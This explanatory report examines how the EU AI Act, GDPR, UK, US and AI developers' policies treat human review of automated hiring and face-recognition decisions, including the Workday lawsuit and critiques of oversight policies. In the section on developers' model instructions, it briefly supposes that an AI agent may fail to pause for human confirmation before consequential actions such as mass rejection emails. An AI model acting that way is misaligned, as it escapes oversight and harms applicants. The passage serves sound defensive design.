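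The same reasoning could apply when software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20. The ruling was about credit, so it does not settle the question for hiring. An employer whose recruiters regularly search the lower-ranked applications would have a better defence.

The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. Evidence that recruiters read the applications and catch planted errors would be a more convincing defence than a count of how often they go against the software's advice.

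The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but it does not require a person to decide every case. These systems include software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, according to the summary of the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines in McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, adds that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision that a person makes.

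The Act exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks from its high-risk rules, unless the system profiles people. Software that only books interviews could therefore be exempt, but software that ranks applicants on their skills and experience would not be.

Systems that identify people at a distance by their faces are also high-risk. A camera that looks for guns or intruders without identifying anyone probably falls outside the biometric category. The Act's strictest rules may therefore not cover an alarm like the one at Kenwood High School, even though such an alarm can lead to armed officers being sent to a student.

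### Where face recognition is restricted

The EU's AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* notes that police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system. London's watchlists, which can include people who must obey court orders, would go beyond these exceptions.

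The rules for searching stored footage are looser. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that police looking for a suspect or convicted person must request authorisation before using the system or within 48 hours of using it. They do not need authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the crime. Every search must be linked to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and police may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the result.

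That last rule would forbid an arrest like the one Osorio alleges, in which a face match was the only evidence. But the exempted first search, when the suspect is still unknown, needs no approval from outside the police. The risk of finding an innocent lookalike is greatest in that search, so the main protection is the detective's own investigation.

Some uses are unlawful even with human review. The EU AI Act bans software that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines apply this ban to job candidates too. An employer may not use software to score applicants on how enthusiastic their faces look, even if a recruiter checks every score.

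### When the EU rules apply

The bans on live police face recognition and emotion recognition at work have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and biometric systems. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the delay does not suspend duties that already apply. Article 22 of the GDPR also remains in force, so employers need to consider human review before December 2027.

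Systems already on the market on that date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using an older ranking tool that does not meet the rules. Public authorities must make systems intended for their use comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

The 2026 regulation also changed two rules that affect reviewers. Employers now only have to take measures to help staff learn about AI, rather than ensure that they understand it well enough. Deployers of high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This makes it easier for an employer to compare selection rates between groups.

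### The United Kingdom

Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main provisions on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, generally allows organisations to make significant decisions about people without human involvement. Organisations must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

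A British employer could therefore reject applicants automatically and have a person review only the cases of those who ask. This resembles the design discussed earlier, in which a manager answers for the error rate and applicants can appeal. But it works only if applicants learn that software rejected them and a reviewer reaches their case before someone else gets the job.

No British statute deals specifically with live face recognition. Police rely on general powers, data protection and human rights law, and their own policies, including the Metropolitan Police policy that the High Court upheld in April 2026.

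### The United States

No general federal law requires a person to review an automated hiring decision. The table shows the main rules in four places that have regulated hiring software.

| Place | Must a person review? | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy rules | No, but using software without real human involvement triggers extra duties | Notify people, explain the decision on request, and offer an opt-out unless an exception applies | Existing users have until 1 January 2027 |
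| California civil rights rules | No | Avoid discriminating through automated systems and keep records for four years | 1 October 2025 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act | On appeal, if technically feasible | Guard against discrimination and notify applicants | Postponed to 30 June 2026 |
| Illinois | No | Avoid discriminatory use of AI and tell applicants about its use | 1 January 2026 |
| New York City | No | Commission a yearly bias audit and notify candidates | Enforcement began in July 2023 |

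Colorado's lawmakers postponed their 2024 act while they negotiated a narrower version, so an employer there should check the current statute before designing an appeal process. In California, one way to avoid offering an opt-out is to let people appeal to someone with the authority to overturn the decision.

Illinois also has an older law on recorded interviews. An employer who uses AI to analyse them must explain how the AI works and get the applicant's consent. If the employer relies solely on that analysis to decide who gets an in-person interview, it must also report the race and ethnicity of the applicants who do and do not advance.

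New York City's law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence. An employer can therefore decide that the law does not apply because its recruiters use the score as one factor among many. Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found bias audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have so much discretion over whether it covers them.

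Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### What counts as review

Laws that require human involvement usually describe the reviewer's position and abilities. Under European regulators' guidelines on Article 22, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, should consider all the relevant data, and must not approve the software's output merely as a token gesture.

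Under Britain's 2025 act, organisations judging whether human involvement is "meaningful" must consider how far profiling determined the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its AI guidance that reviewers should weigh an AI system's recommendation against other factors and be able to overrule it. The regulator has been updating this guidance, which predates the act.

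California's privacy rules count human involvement only if the person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves 300 rejections an hour might meet the first and third conditions, but could hardly do the required analysis in the 12 seconds available for each.

The AI Act divides these duties between the provider and the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables reviewers to:

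- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The deployer must choose and support reviewers who have the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if there is reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

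Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because a recruiter can know about the problem and still follow a biased ranking, as many sceptical participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment did. Awareness is also only one item in a list of things reviewers must be enabled to do "as appropriate and proportionate", and the list sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A shop could therefore need two confirmations before asking someone to leave, while police might need only one before stopping them.

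Neither reviewer should see the other's answer before giving their own, so that the two checks stay separate. Even then, both could wrongly confirm the same lookalike as a match, and the rule does not require them to look for evidence beyond the pictures.

The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse overrides. An employer that can also show what share of errors its reviewers catch, and that they have the authority to reopen decisions, will have much better evidence of meaningful review than one with only a signature on every rejection.

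### Who is liable

An employer usually keeps its legal responsibility when it buys software from a vendor, but the vendor can become liable too. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that, after the SCHUFA ruling, the credit agency must comply with Article 22 as well as the lender. A company that scores applicants for many employers could be in a similar position.

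According to the Council of the EU's text of the AI Act, an employer can also take on a provider's duties if it changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants might therefore have to meet the provider's requirements for documentation, testing and oversight, which are much heavier than a deployer's. The original developer may not have to help if it has clearly ruled out such uses.

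The main American test of a vendor's liability is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in a California federal court in 2023. Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He and other plaintiffs allege that the software discriminates by race, age, sex and disability. One plaintiff alleges that it can screen out people with health problems by using indirect signs, such as gaps in employment. Workday denies this. It says its tools look only at job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

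The court has not found that Workday discriminated. Its main rulings concern which claims can proceed and what evidence the plaintiffs can obtain.

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Workday could plausibly be the employers' "agent", so claims against it can proceed. |
| May 2025 | Applicants aged over 40 can join the age claim for now, but Workday can challenge this later. |
| May 2026 | Workday does not have to hand over bias-testing data that its lawyers had curated. |
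| June 2026 | Claims under California law and a disability claim can proceed. A claim of bias against Asian Americans cannot. |
| July 2026 | Workday cannot immediately appeal a ruling that lets applicants bring age claims based on unequal effects. |

In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing explains that a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss decides whether the plaintiffs would have a legal claim if everything they allege were true. A judge who rejects the motion has not decided that the allegations are true.

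The ruling on whether Workday acted as the employers' agent depended heavily on how much of the hiring decision its software allegedly makes, according to Akin's *Court allows discrimination claims against AI hiring tool to proceed*. The court thought it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of advancing and rejecting candidates. A vendor whose software only stores applications would be harder to sue on this basis.

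In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin went further under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that an agent can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Applicants in other states may also be able to sue under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California. The judge struck out a separate theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the same tools on its own applicants, because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

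The age claim survived at this stage even though employers made the final choice. Lin allowed it to proceed as a collective case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. She said common evidence could show whether the system put older applicants at a disadvantage, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations. If the software ranks older people lower, recruiters may never see them. Workday could still win by showing that the software doesn't rank them lower, or that employers used it too differently for a single case.

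Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the test data. This may encourage vendors to run bias tests through their lawyers so that they can keep the results confidential. A buyer may be unable to obtain those results after a dispute begins, so it should ask for them in the contract or test the software itself.

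### What AI developers' policies require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also restrict how customers use their models. A recruitment company that builds software on one of these models has to follow the developer's policy as well as the law. The table compares OpenAI's policy of October 2025, Anthropic's of September 2025 and Google's of December 2024. Developers revise these policies often, so a deployer needs to check the version in its current contract.

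| Developer | Hiring decisions | Policing and biometrics |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prohibits automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review | Applies the same rule to law enforcement, and prohibits live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement |
| Anthropic | Requires a qualified professional to review the output first, and disclosure that AI was used | Prohibits tracking people without consent, including by face recognition, and deciding on parole or sentencing |
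| Google | Prohibits automated decisions that materially harm individual rights without human supervision in areas such as employment | Prohibits tracking people without consent and using biometrics without legally required consent |

As written, these rules are stricter than most American law. OpenAI's policy would require human review of a high-stakes hiring decision in Illinois, although state law would not. But none of the three companies specifies how long a review should take or how many errors the reviewer should catch. Google's word "supervision" could cover a manager who oversees the process without reading each application. Anthropic limits its requirements for hiring to products that serve consumers directly, so they may not apply to software an employer uses internally.

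The policies also have little effect on much of the security industry. Specialist vendors often train their own models to match faces or detect guns, and a police force that buys such a product may never agree to OpenAI's or Google's terms.

The developers also publish documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to limit side effects and to check with the user when an action could be costly or hard to reverse. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks for special caution before potentially destructive actions, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Under Google's instructions for a Gemini model that operates a computer, a certain signal means the user must confirm the next step, and developers may not bypass it.

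These instructions work best when the model itself takes the consequential action. An AI agent about to send 480 rejection emails can stop and ask a recruiter. If a model only returns a score, such as 43 out of 100, it has no such opportunity, because other software may reject everyone below 50 without notifying it. A model may also fail to follow its instructions. The employer should therefore build the pause into its own system, for example by blocking each rejection email until a recruiter approves it.

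How well developers enforce their usage policies is hard to assess. They monitor how people use their models and can close accounts, but their public reports of misuse mostly concern fraud, hacking and political influence campaigns. A request to score a CV looks the same whether or not a recruiter will read the CV afterwards, so a developer can seldom tell whether a customer is breaking the rule on human review. It would have to rely on audits, complaints or the customer's word. The policies therefore give applicants little protection in advance, though they do give a developer grounds to cut off a customer after a scandal.

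### Whether requiring human review can make matters worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), University of Michigan professor Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibit decisions made solely by software, some require that officials be able to overrule it, and others require officials' involvement to be meaningful. All of them depend on people being able to recognise and correct an algorithm's errors. Green reviewed the research on how people use algorithms and concluded that they mostly cannot do this reliably.

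Green thinks laws requiring human oversight can do harm as well as fail to protect people from bad software. A government that promises human oversight can justify buying an unreliable system that the public would otherwise reject. When the system makes a mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved it. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, but Green is criticising the law.

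Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would also have to provide evidence that the oversight works. The public could then examine the agency's case, and the agency could not proceed without democratic approval.

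For live face recognition, this would mean that before police put up the cameras, they have to show how often officers correct a false match and under what conditions. A policy telling officers not to rely on the alert alone would not be enough. The evidence could come from a test with planted errors or from a three-arm experiment.

The AI Act will require police and other public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight, but it does not have to show that reviewers catch errors. They must report the results to a regulator and do not need public approval.

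Green's proposal has drawbacks. An agency may need to run a limited trial to obtain the evidence, and somebody has to decide how good the results must be. His standard could also keep out software that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would assist, unless the agency has to defend its existing process with the same kind of evidence. Green was writing about governments, and a private employer has no electorate, so a regulator, a works council or an independent auditor would have to take the public's place.

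A different objection is that reviewers do more than catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several other purposes, including giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the person affected and making somebody accountable. A reviewer who rarely notices the software's mistakes unaided may still correct one when an applicant points it out, because the applicant brings information that neither the software nor the reviewer had. Shaun Thompson's identity documents were such information, though they could help only if an officer was willing to act on them.

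This is a good reason to give people a human to appeal to, and Green's argument does not count against it. It is a much weaker reason to have someone approve every decision in advance, because a hurried reviewer who never hears from the applicant gives them neither an accurate review nor a hearing. People also need to know that something has gone wrong before they can appeal, so an employer that offers appeals still needs to check a random sample of the applications its software rejected.
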